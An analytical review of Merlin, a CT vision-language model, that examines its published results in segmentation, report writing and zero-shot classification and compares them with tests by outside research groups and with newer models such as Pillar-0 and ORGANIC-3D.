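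Both networks process whole volumes, so the result doesn't show whether using volumes works better than using slices. Merlin's lead, if real, comes from its pretraining on Stanford's scans and records. The developers did not include a network pretrained on CT images alone, so part of the lead may come just from pretraining on CT scans. They also report no comparison with the risk calculators that doctors already use, which need only facts such as age, blood pressure and smoking history.

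### Outlining organs

To test segmentation, the developers added a decoder that turns Merlin's features into a full-size map of organs. They used 401 scans from the public TotalSegmentator dataset, 293 for training and 34 for testing. The correct outlines come from that dataset, so they don't depend on Stanford's codes or reports, unlike the answers in most of the other tests.

The Dice score measures the overlap between a predicted outline and the correct one:

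Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (predicted voxels + correct voxels)

If a model outlines 100 voxels, the organ fills 120 and the two share 90, the score is 180/220, or 0.82.

With a tenth of the training scans (about 29), Merlin's average Dice score was 4.7% higher than that of nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation system that configures itself to the data. Merlin did better on 12 of the 20 structures, and its largest gain was 41% on the prostate. Under the most likely interpretations of these percentages, the prostate alone accounted for between a fifth and almost half of the average lead. Only some of the 34 test patients can have had a prostate.

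With all the training scans, nnU-Net scored about 0.006 higher than Merlin. The developers' own figures therefore contradict their claim that Merlin outperforms single-task models "across all tasks". NIH's statement that Merlin "exceeded or matched" those models is easier to defend here.

Comparing three copies of Merlin's network that started from Merlin's, ImageNet's and random weights is a better test of the role of supervision. Merlin's weights worked best, but the scores differed by only about 0.01. Codes and reports describe what is wrong with a patient but rarely where an organ's edge lies, so it makes sense that learning from them helps little with outlining organs.

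### Writing reports

To generate reports, the developers connected Merlin to RadLlama-7B, a language model already adapted to radiology reports. A single added layer converts the features at each of the 490 positions in Merlin's final grid into an input for the language model. The developers trained this layer and used LoRA to adjust about 5% of the language model's weights. The combined model writes the report one organ system at a time.

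They compared Merlin's reports with those of RadFM, a general radiology model, using several measures of similarity to the radiologist's report. The most relevant is RadGraph-F1, which measures how closely two texts match in their findings and in details such as location and severity. Merlin scored 0.293 on full reports and RadFM scored 0.008. RadFM was a weak baseline because it had not learned Stanford's template, and its near-zero score partly reflects a different writing style.

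Merlin's scores also varied greatly between sections:

| Section | Merlin's RadGraph-F1 |
|---|---|
| Adrenal glands | 0.879 |
| Spleen | 0.805 |
| Pancreas | 0.748 |
| Kidneys and ureters | 0.387 |
| Lower chest | 0.319 |
| Digestive tract | 0.167 |

The highest scores are for organs that radiologists usually describe as "normal", which may explain why the scores are so high. Results on another measure, BLEU, support this explanation. BLEU usually counts matching runs of one to four words, and a one-word entry has no runs of two or more. Merlin's BLEU score for the spleen was only 0.002, despite a high RadGraph score. A program that wrote "normal" in every section might do well on the adrenal glands and spleen, but the developers don't report that baseline.

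The two sample reports show successes and errors that can't be seen in the averages. For the patient who had a Whipple procedure, Merlin correctly described the surgery under "pancreas", where the radiologist had left the template's "normal". But it mentioned fluid around only one lung when there was fluid around both, and it described the uterus as surgically absent although the radiologist had seen a fibroid in it. It also gave a series and image number for a fluid collection. Merlin receives a single resampled volume without such numbers, so it can only have been imitating the reports it trained on.

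The second report contradicts itself. It attributes a slightly wide bile duct to an earlier gallbladder removal but then describes the gallbladder as normal. It places a cyst in the left kidney but later states that the kidneys have no lesions. Writing each section separately probably makes such contradictions more likely.

The developers acknowledge that Merlin tends to leave out abnormal findings, and in a third example it missed gallstones that were visible on the scan. Such omissions are a serious fault in a draft report because a radiologist can delete a false statement more easily than notice a missing finding.

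### How the developers computed F1

The 30 findings in the zero-shot test range from an enlarged spleen to appendicitis. If a share π of the cases is positive, a program that always answers "yes" has

F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

as *RUBRIC* (2026), a paper on unbalanced classification, shows. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, this gives the baseline of 0.667 mentioned earlier. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) includes a proof that answering "yes" every time is the best strategy for a model that gives every case the same score.

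The baseline applies only if the developers balanced the classes and calculated F1 for the positive cases. The developers say they balanced each finding, and *Organ-Aware Attention Improves CT Triage and Classification* (Dahal, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) also describes the published scores as coming from a balanced subset. The developers don't specify the type of F1. Some researchers average the F1 for positives with the F1 for negatives. Always answering "yes" would then score only 0.333.

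The developers almost certainly reported F1 for positives, so 0.667 is the correct baseline. The weakest models, OpenCLIP and BiomedCLIP, which had no CT training, averaged 0.276 and 0.285. On balanced classes, an F1 averaged over both classes falls below 0.333 only if a model is wrong more often than right, but an F1 for positives can fall that low simply because the model usually answers "no".

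The Merlin team's choice of test cases probably made the task easier. They searched the reports for phrases describing each finding as present or absent, checked the matches by hand, and then used the same phrases as prompts. Myronenko and colleagues note that the test excludes cases in which the report doesn't mention the finding. The search could also miss positives that radiologists described in unusual words. *ORGANIC3D* (2026), a study of CT vision-language models, reports that Merlin's released label file leaves 74% of positive findings unlabelled. The missing cases may include many less typical ones.

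The developers tested the 31st finding, spinal fracture, on VerSe, a public dataset with fractures graded at each vertebra. Merlin's F1 was 0.767, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.87. The developers used the known fracture locations to choose which part of the volume to give the model, or the centre of the volume if the scan had no fracture. Merlin therefore didn't have to find the fractures, and the images from the two groups may have shown different parts of the spine.

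### Results at three outside hospitals

The external tests cover 37,855 abdominal scans from three hospitals and 6,243 chest scans from one of them. The data were new, but co-authors ran the model at sites 1 and 3, so the testing there was not independent. The table compares the abdominal scans with Stanford's test set.

| | Stanford | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 54.5 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
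| Slices thicker than 3 mm | 0.1% | 98.1% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Main scanner maker | GE (61%) | GE (99.6%) | Canon (95.7%) | GE (91.5%) |
| Scans at 120 kilovolts | 56.7% | 59.8% | 95.4% | 91.5% |
| Mean tube current (milliamperes) | 440 | 161 | 220 | 329 |

At site 1, the out-of-state hospital, Merlin's F1 was 0.647, slightly below the 0.667 baseline, though its 95% confidence interval (0.607 to 0.678) includes the baseline. If the developers balanced the cases there as they did at Stanford, a program that always answered "yes" would have done about as well by this measure.

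Merlin may still have learned something useful for site 1. A model that finds 55% of the positives and wrongly flags 15% of the negatives also has an F1 of 0.647, but it is right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for always answering "yes". Such a model might only need a lower cut-off between "yes" and "no". The developers report no AUROC that would settle the question.

Slice thickness could plausibly explain the lower score. Each value in a CT image is an average over the thickness of the slice. If a gallstone 2 mm thick has a value of 200 HU and the bile around it 10 HU, a 1 mm slice through the stone shows 200 HU. A 5 mm slice that contains the whole stone shows 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 10, or 86 HU. Merlin's preprocessing then calculates new slices every 3 mm, but it can't recover the lost contrast.

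The developers also think the varied wording of site 1's reports probably explains the slight drop in performance. But in zero-shot classification, Merlin compares the scan with the same prompts as before. The hospital's reports affect only the labels, which the developers made by searching the reports for the phrases they had used at Stanford. At a hospital with more varied wording, this search would miss more cases and could mislabel some.

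The confidence intervals suggest that the search missed many cases. Site 1's interval is 2.5 times as wide as Stanford's, even though it had more scans. An interval's width usually shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, which would mean site 1 had only roughly a sixth as many usable cases. The developers describe checking labels by hand at Stanford but not at site 1, so label errors may explain part of the drop.

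Site 1's patients were also older, and its scans used a much lower tube current, which makes images noisier unless thicker slices compensate. With so many differences, the developers can't say how much each one mattered. They could have isolated the effect of slice thickness by merging Stanford's thin slices into thicker ones and repeating the test.

Site 2 is a better test of a change in scanner. Its slices were thin, like Stanford's, but almost all of its scans came from Canon machines, and Merlin's training data included no Canon scans. Manufacturers use different methods to turn X-ray measurements into images, so sharpness and noise can differ even for the same patient. Site 3 used mostly GE machines and thin slices, and differed from Stanford mainly in patient age and tube voltage. The developers labeled Site 3's reports with a language model instead of phrase matching, so its scores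 are not strictly comparable with those from the other sites.

Merlin outperformed the best slice-based model by an average of 19.7% across the three sites. At site 1, F1 fell by 25.5% for the models that merge slices, about twice Merlin's 12.4% drop. This is only weak evidence for whole-volume training, because the slice-merging models are biased towards answering "no".

### Chest scans

For the chest test, the developers froze Merlin's image encoder and trained a linear probe for each of 24 conditions on 57,468 chest scans from site 3. A language model had extracted the labels from the reports. On the 6,243 test scans, Merlin's average AUROC was equal to CT-FM's, 24.7% higher than CT-CLIP's, and 14.0% higher than that of M3FM, a model built for lung cancer screening.

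Merlin's training material included part of the chest, although NIH described the chest as "completely absent" from it. Abdominal scans usually include the bottom of the lungs, and the lower chest was one of the 12 regions into which the developers split the reports. Several of the 24 conditions, including fluid around the lungs, liver cysts and hiatal hernia, also appear on abdominal scans. Conditions higher in the chest are a harder test of how well Merlin's training transfers to the chest.

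The probes also benefited from training on almost four times as many labelled scans as Merlin had seen in pretraining. The result shows that Merlin's features are useful for chest scans when there are labels to train with, but not that Merlin can read a chest scan without further training.

The developers attribute Merlin's performance to both full-volume processing and training on several kinds of records. Full-volume processing can't explain Merlin's lead over CT-CLIP, which also takes in whole volumes. CT-CLIP learned from reports too, so text supervision isn't an obvious explanation either. Merlin's tie with CT-FM, which learned from far more scans but no text, is better evidence that supervision helps.

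## Tests of Merlin and its data by other research groups

Other groups have found Merlin's image encoder useful once they train something on top of it, but the released model does poorly at zero-shot classification. In the broadest outside comparison, its average AUROC on Stanford's test scans was 0.603. Another model trained on the same scans and reports reached 0.797, so the low score is due more to how Merlin was trained on the hospital's records than to a lack of information in them.

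### Zero-shot classification on Stanford's scans

In *ORGANIC-3D* (2026), Liu, Ahmed and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested eleven public CT encoders on 5,109 exams from Merlin's test split. They kept every encoder frozen and used each model's published prompts. They scored each finding by how much better the scan matched a phrase affirming the finding than a phrase denying it.

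The table shows selected results, along with scores on CT-RATE, a public chest CT dataset. COLIPRI is an encoder developed only on chest scans. Jolia was trained on Merlin's scans and two collections of chest scans, with a separate learned query for each anatomical concept. RADAR+ appears twice, once trained only on Merlin's scans and once with its published weights.

| Encoder | Training scans | Separate image features per organ | AUROC, Stanford abdomen | AUROC, CT-RATE chest |
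|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORGANIC-3D | Merlin's and CT-RATE's | Yes | 0.877 | 0.877 |
| RADAR+, published | Over 400,000 private exams | Yes | 0.839 | 0.703 |
| COLIPRI, trained further | Merlin's and CT-RATE's | No | 0.827 | 0.864 |
| RADAR+, Merlin's scans only | Merlin's | Yes | 0.797 | 0.736 |
| Jolia | Merlin's and chest | Yes | 0.713 | 0.753 |
| COLIPRI | Chest | No | 0.655 | 0.822 |
| Merlin | Merlin's | No | 0.603 | 0.589 |
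| CT-CLIP | Chest | No | 0.571 | 0.732 |

Merlin ranked fourth of the eleven public encoders on Stanford's scans, behind RADAR+, Jolia and COLIPRI. COLIPRI's higher rank is surprising because its training data included no abdominal exams.

An AUROC of 0.603 is hard to reconcile with the zero-shot F1 of 0.741 that Merlin's developers reported. If the classes are balanced and the scores of positive and negative cases follow bell curves of equal width, an F1 of 0.741 requires an AUROC of about 0.80. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.603 allows an F1 of at most 0.67, no better than the always-"yes" baseline.

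Different labels explain a small part of this gap. The released label file misses most positive findings, so Liu and colleagues had one language model extract new labels from the full reports and a second one confirm them. Merlin's AUROC was 0.603 on the new labels and 0.643 on the released ones. Every other encoder except fVLM also scored two to eight points higher on the released labels, which supports the suspicion that the developers' phrase search had picked out easier cases. The rest of the gap could come from the choice of balanced cases, some difference in how the two groups ran the model, or both, but nobody outside can check without the developers' list of test cases.

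Radiologists did not re-read the scans for the new labels. The audit can therefore detect findings that are in the reports but missing from the label file, though not findings that radiologists missed when they first read the scans.

### Zero-shot tests at other hospitals

Tests elsewhere have produced similarly low scores. Myronenko and colleagues ran the released model on 3,002 chest scans from CT-RATE and got an AUROC of 0.662 over 18 abnormalities. They paired prompts such as "pleural effusion is present" with "No pleural effusion". When they changed the negative prompt to "pleural effusion is not present", the AUROC fell to 0.593. The two negative prompts have the same medical meaning, so the drop suggests that the text encoder depends heavily on wording, perhaps because Stanford's reports usually state negatives with "no".

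*Semantically Calibrated Evidence Composition for CT Vision-Language Learning* (You, Gong and Chu, 2026) lists a higher zero-shot AUROC for Merlin on CT-RATE, 0.728. The paper doesn't describe how this score was obtained, and it may belong to a version of Merlin retrained on chest scans.

Kartika and colleagues tested how well Merlin detects liver cancer on portal venous CT scans from Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan. The liver is one of the abdominal organs Merlin was built for. About 43% of the 676 test scans showed hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common primary liver cancer, and many of the other patients had fatty liver, hepatitis or cysts. Before any adaptation, Merlin had an AUROC of 0.65 (95% CI 0.61 to 0.69) and an F1 of 0.61. Always answering "yes" would give an F1 of 0.60.

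The same test shows how misleading F1 can be when comparing models. BiomedCLIP, the slice-based model that Merlin's developers used as a baseline, had an F1 of 0.01 because it classified almost every patient as negative and found only one of the cancers. Yet it ranked the patients about as well as Merlin did, with an AUROC of 0.60 and a confidence interval of 0.56 to 0.65 that overlaps Merlin's. The same bias toward negative results probably inflated Merlin's lead over slice-based models in the developers' own zero-shot tests.

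Kartika and colleagues also repeated the spinal fracture test on the VerSe dataset. Merlin's F1 was 0.76, close to the developers' 0.767, so the released weights reproduce that result. But the published precision and recall imply that about 65% of the cases had fractures. Answering "yes" for every case would then give an F1 of 0.79 and an accuracy of 65%, both higher than Merlin's 0.76 and 63%. If the developers tested on the same mix of cases, their fracture result is not evidence that Merlin can recognise a fracture without further training.

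### Recommendations for incidental findings

Radiologists often notice a cyst or small mass while looking for something else, and published guidelines set out what to do about it. Tankel, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *INFORM-CT*, tried to automate this at GE HealthCare and Boston Medical Center. In their system, a language model converts a guideline into a Python program that calls tools to outline lesions and measure their size and density. The program uses a frozen Merlin for descriptive judgements, such as whether a mass looks benign.

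They compared the system with Merlin alone. For that baseline, they wrote out every path through the guideline's decision tree, added the patient's background, and chose the path whose text best matched the scan. GPT-4o derived the correct answers from the radiologists' reports.

| Organ | Scans | Random choice | Merlin alone | INFORM-CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver | 168 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 63.1% |
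| Kidney | 98 | 16.7% | 48.8% | 60.0% |
| Pancreas | 188 | 7.1% | 11.2% | 41.5% |

Merlin alone was barely better than chance for the liver and pancreas. The kidney result looks better, but its accuracy and F1 are inconsistent. The usual class-weighted F1 can't be lower than the square of the accuracy, so it should be at least 0.24 here, but Tankel and colleagues report 0.14.

The baseline used Merlin for a task it wasn't trained to do. The liver guideline depends on whether a mass is larger than 1 cm or 1.5 cm, but Merlin compresses the whole abdomen into one embedding, and its training texts describe anatomy rather than decision rules. When Tankel and colleagues also used Merlin for the outlining step, the full system's accuracy on the liver fell from 63.1% to 20.5%. The study is good evidence that a whole-scan embedding can't replace measurement. A better-trained model of the same design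 would probably fail too, so the study is weak evidence about the quality of Merlin's training.

### The frozen encoder with a trained classifier

Merlin seems to perform much better when researchers discard the text encoder and train a classifier on the frozen image features. Myronenko and colleagues cite another group that reached an AUROC of 0.798 on CT-RATE this way, 14 points above the best zero-shot score Myronenko and colleagues obtained themselves.

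You et al. report a score of 0.826 for a linear probe on Merlin's features. COLIPRI scored the same, and CT-FM, the encoder trained on 148,000 scans without text, scored slightly lower at 0.821. On RadChestCT, a chest dataset from a different source, Merlin scored 0.709, COLIPRI 0.712 and CT-FM 0.685. You et al.'s own chest model scored higher than all three on both tests, with 0.870 on the first and 0.766 on RadChestCT.

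These are good results for an encoder trained on 15,331 abdominal scans. The image features contain enough information to recognise many chest abnormalities, but comparing them with short phrases does not extract it. Part of the 14-point difference arises because Merlin had little chance to learn phrases about the upper chest. The low zero-shot scores on Stanford's abdominal scans suggest that there are other causes too.

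### Further training on another hospital's reports

Kartika and colleagues then adapted Merlin with 2,124 scans from 1,276 of the Taiwanese hospital's patients. They used the same contrastive method as Merlin's developers, in batches of 18, with reports split by region. They used a language model to split the reports, which were free text and didn't follow Stanford's template. Training used no diagnosis codes or cancer labels.

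| Model | AUROC before adaptation | AUROC after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Merlin, training about 1% of the weights | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| Merlin, training all the weights | 0.65 | 0.82 |

This is the most direct outside test of Merlin's method of learning from reports. Training on about 2,000 ordinary reports raised AUROC by 17 points at a hospital with different scanners, patients and reporting habits. Merlin also performed much better than BiomedCLIP after both were trained on the same pairs, although the experiment doesn't show how much of that advantage came from using whole volumes and how much from Merlin's earlier training on CT. Kartika and colleagues cite a review in which supervised liver cancer models had an average AUROC of 0.95, so reports alone are still a poor substitute for labels when the task is known in advance.

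The starting temperature of the contrastive loss affected AUROC. When all the weights were trained, AUROC was 0.77 at a starting value of 0.07, 0.82 at 1.0 and 0.75 at 10. Lower temperatures penalise the most similar mismatched reports more heavily. In a dataset where many patients have similar livers, many of those reports will also be true of the scan, which may be why 1.0 worked better than 0.07.

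Adaptation also made the model worse at other tasks. Training all the weights lowered F1 on the fracture test from 0.76 to 0.31. Training only the small added matrices, with LoRA and a version of it for convolutional networks, lowered F1 only to 0.65 and cut memory use from about 48 to 28 gigabytes.

### Scans without contrast in Egypt

Only 0.26% of the volumes in Merlin's dataset are identified as non-contrast. Elbakry, Sheha and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Center Benchmark for Abdominal Disease Diagnosis and Report Generation*, tested how well Merlin adapts to non-contrast scans. They collected non-contrast and contrast scans from 1,254 patients at two Egyptian centres and took the correct answers from reports written with the contrast images available. They fine-tuned each model on 760 patients from the first centre, then tested it on 219 other patients from that centre and 169 from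 the second.

The benchmark includes Pillar-0, a newer model trained on far more scans than Merlin, and M3D, a general 3D medical model. The table gives the average AUROC over 53 conditions in 15 organs.

| Model | Non-contrast, first centre | Non-contrast, second centre | Several phases, first centre | Several phases, second centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merlin | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.765 | 0.686 |
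| Pillar-0 | 0.690 | 0.627 | 0.738 | 0.667 |
| M3D | 0.662 | 0.593 | 0.697 | 0.624 |

Merlin and Pillar-0 tied on non-contrast scans. Merlin was slightly ahead on scans with several phases, but the groups are small and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Results also differed between organs, which the averages don't show. On non-contrast scans from the first centre, Merlin did better on the liver (0.740 against 0.718), while Pillar-0 did better on the pancreas (0.803 against 0.762) and the kidneys (0.637 against 0.586).

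Merlin scored 0.765 on scans with contrast and 0.691 on scans without it, from which Elbakry and colleagues conclude that it keeps over 90% of its diagnostic power. This is too generous, because guessing scores 0.5. Merlin kept 72% of its advantage over chance.

Merlin did less well at writing reports. Its GREEN score, which a language model assigns from 0 to 100 by comparing a report's findings and errors with the original, rose from 6.3 to 35.0 after fine-tuning. CT2Rep, a model designed for chest CT, reached 65.0 after the same fine-tuning. At the second centre, CT2Rep scored 40.5 and Merlin 26.6. Pretraining on abdominal scans evidently mattered less for report writing than the design of the component that generates the text.

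*Multimodal Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts for 3D Medical Vision-Language Modeling* (2026) reports another test of Merlin on private scans of patients with and without pancreatic cancer. Merlin had a sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 87.9%. These results are far better than its zero-shot results on liver cancer, as expected of a model trained for the specific task.

### Pillar-0's own comparison

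*Pillar-0* (2025) reports a clearer win over Merlin than the Egyptian benchmark does. Its developers trained the model on 42,990 abdominal and pelvic CTs, 2.8 times as many as Merlin was trained on, plus chest CTs, head CTs and breast MRIs. On 14,230 abdominal test exams from the same academic centre, the model's average AUROC was 0.864. Across all the body regions, it beat Merlin and three other models by 7.8 to 15.8 points.

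Pillar-0 has an advantage in tests at the centre that supplied its training data, as Merlin does in tests at Stanford. Pillar-0's developers report that it also beat Merlin on Stanford's dataset, which is better evidence because Merlin had the advantage there. Four of the study's authors also co-wrote the *Nature* paper, so the study isn't fully independent of Merlin, but that gives them no obvious reason to understate Merlin's performance.

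Pillar-0 differs from Merlin in more than the amount of data. Its encoder works at several scales and receives each scan at 11 contrast settings, which makes small differences between soft tissues easier to pick up than in Merlin's single wide range. Its text encoder, a language-model embedding network with 8 billion parameters, stays frozen during training. Jolia comes closest to testing the encoder separately. According to Myronenko and colleagues, it uses a smaller version of Pillar-0's encoder, trained from scratch on public scans that include Merlin's. Jolia beat Merlin on Stanford's scans (0.713 against 0.603), but it also had chest scans, Pillar-0's text encoder and its own organ queries, so it is uncertain how much each change contributed. The tie in Egypt suggests that a few hundred local examples can remove much of Pillar-0's advantage.

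### What the stronger models changed

The two versions of RADAR+ provide the best available comparison between the effects of method and data quantity. When trained on Merlin's scans, RADAR+ was a much better zero-shot classifier than Merlin, with an AUROC 19 points higher on the same test. The published version, trained on about 26 times as many exams, scored only four points higher still. The extra exams came from other hospitals, so 400,000 Stanford exams would probably add more than four points.

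It would be easy to credit the whole 19 points to RADAR+'s organ-level matching, but the experiments behind ORGANIC-3D suggest otherwise. Liu and colleagues at Mount Sinai started from COLIPRI and added one component at a time:

| Version | AUROC, Stanford abdomen |
|---|---|
| COLIPRI as released | 0.655 |
| Trained further on Merlin's and CT-RATE's scans | 0.827 |
| With learned queries for each organ | 0.855 |
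| With each sentence matched only to its organ's features | 0.878 |
| With training on edited scans (final ORGANIC-3D) | 0.877 |

In this test, a model without organ-level matching scored 22 points higher than Merlin after training on the same abdominal scans plus the chest scans of CT-RATE. Adding organ-level matching raised the score by another five points. The model without it also differed from Merlin in its encoder, a 3D transformer pretrained on chest CT, and in its training targets, which were single report sentences and labels for individual findings. It used 16 scans per batch, slightly fewer than Merlin's 18, so small batches can't explain Merlin's lower score.

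The choice of encoder may not be the main reason either, since Merlin's own image encoder reached 0.758 when Gao and colleagues trained it on single sentences. The labels differ from those at Mount Sinai, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that much of Merlin's zero-shot weakness comes from how its training used the reports. Organ-level matching seems to help more on chest scans. Adding organ-specific features to a whole-volume model raised AUROC on CT-RATE from 0.783 to 0.850 in a study by You and colleagues.

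In the Mount Sinai comparison, none of the models that beat Merlin used diagnosis codes. This agrees with the developers' ablations, in which the codes added little.

To build NV-Reason-CT, Myronenko and colleagues connected COLIPRI's encoder to a language model with 4 billion parameters and trained the two together on about 550,000 questions, reports and explanations from 70,111 CT images. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct lists of abnormalities. The model reached an AUROC of 0.871 on CT-RATE. In the Mount Sinai tests, it scored 0.741 on Stanford's scans, which the tests treated as new to it. It recognised abdominal findings in them better than Merlin did, although it had not trained on that hospital's scans. A model that Liu and colleagues built on ORGANIC-3D, which had trained on Stanford's scans, reached 0.876.

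### Whether the scores depend on the right organ

Liu and colleagues also tested for shortcuts, such as recognising a drain instead of the disease, by erasing organs. They filled the organ relevant to each finding with values typical of fat or soft tissue, measured how far AUROC fell, and subtracted the fall after erasing an unrelated organ. If a model detects kidney masses from the kidneys, its AUROC should fall when the kidneys are erased but not when the stomach is.

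On Stanford's scans, the difference was 1.8 points for Merlin, 21.3 for ORGANIC-3D and 22.6 for the version of RADAR+ trained on Merlin's scans. Merlin's score was only about 10 points above chance, which limited how far it could fall, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates Merlin's fault. RADAR+ also analyzes each organ only within an outline, which guarantees much of its result.

Another test compared patients who differed in only one finding, so that a model couldn't succeed by recognising diseases that tend to occur together. Merlin's AUROC was 0.570, compared with 0.799 for the same RADAR+ model and 0.865 for ORGANIC-3D.

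Nearly every model had difficulty distinguishing left from right. Given a sentence from a Stanford report and a copy with the sides swapped, Merlin identified the correct one 53.2% of the time (chance is 50%). The best public encoder reached 57.8%, and ORGANIC-3D reached 63.8%. Contrastive training does little to teach this distinction, because the other reports in a batch usually differ in much more than left and right.

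### Using Merlin's data to locate disease

Merlin's reports and codes rarely give the position of a finding in a form that its training could use. Church, Maqbool and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling 3D Visual Grounding in Abdominal CT*, got positions from the arrows and measurement lines that radiologists at the University of Wisconsin-Madison often draw on images as they read them. The researchers matched these marks to sentences in the reports, mostly by measurement or image number, and used a segmentation model to expand each mark into a 3D outline. This produced 105,000 sentence-outline pairs from 59,000 exams without extra work by radiologists.

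They trained a model, LocusCT, on the pairs and used Merlin's dataset as an external test. They sampled 78 findings, six from each of 13 categories, and a radiologist rated the predicted outlines from 1 to 5. LocusCT located 63 of the 78 findings (81%) well enough to score at least 3, and 49 of the outlines needed at most minor edits before they could be used for measurement. It produced no outline for eight findings. With only 78 findings, the margin of error on the 81% is about nine percentage points. Every sampled sentence also contained a measurement, which favours distinct lesions over vague ones.

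LocusCT uses the same voxel spacing as Merlin. On the Wisconsin group's own test set, it found 17 of 20 kidney stones and 17 of 20 cases of appendicitis, although that resolution could make both harder to detect. Its task was easier than Merlin's because it was given a sentence describing what to look for. The result still suggests that Merlin's grid keeps more detail about small findings than Merlin can use after averaging over the whole scan.

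Merlin's reports can also help train a model to outline tumours. In *Report Supervision* (2026), the developers of R-Super combined the largest public set of outlined pancreatic tumours with 3,696 of Merlin's scan-report pairs, half of them with a tumour. This raised sensitivity to small pancreatic tumours by 7% compared with training on the outlines alone. Once trained, the model needs only the scan.

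Johns Hopkins University extended the method to other organs with Merlin Plus. In its internal validation, R-Super beat a classifier trained on Merlin's data on every detection measure for tumours of the spleen, bladder, gallbladder and adrenal glands. Results for the oesophagus were mixed. Johns Hopkins collaborated with the Stanford group on Merlin Plus, so this evidence is not fully independent, but the comparison is useful because it shows that the reports contributed more when the training program could also link them to organ outlines.

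Little is known about how well Merlin works for different groups of patients. The Taiwanese and Egyptian studies tested it on populations that are poorly represented in Stanford's data, but the scanners, contrast phases and reporting habits also differed, so the lower scores can't be attributed to demography. Researchers could use Stanford's test split to compare Merlin's performance directly by sex and age.
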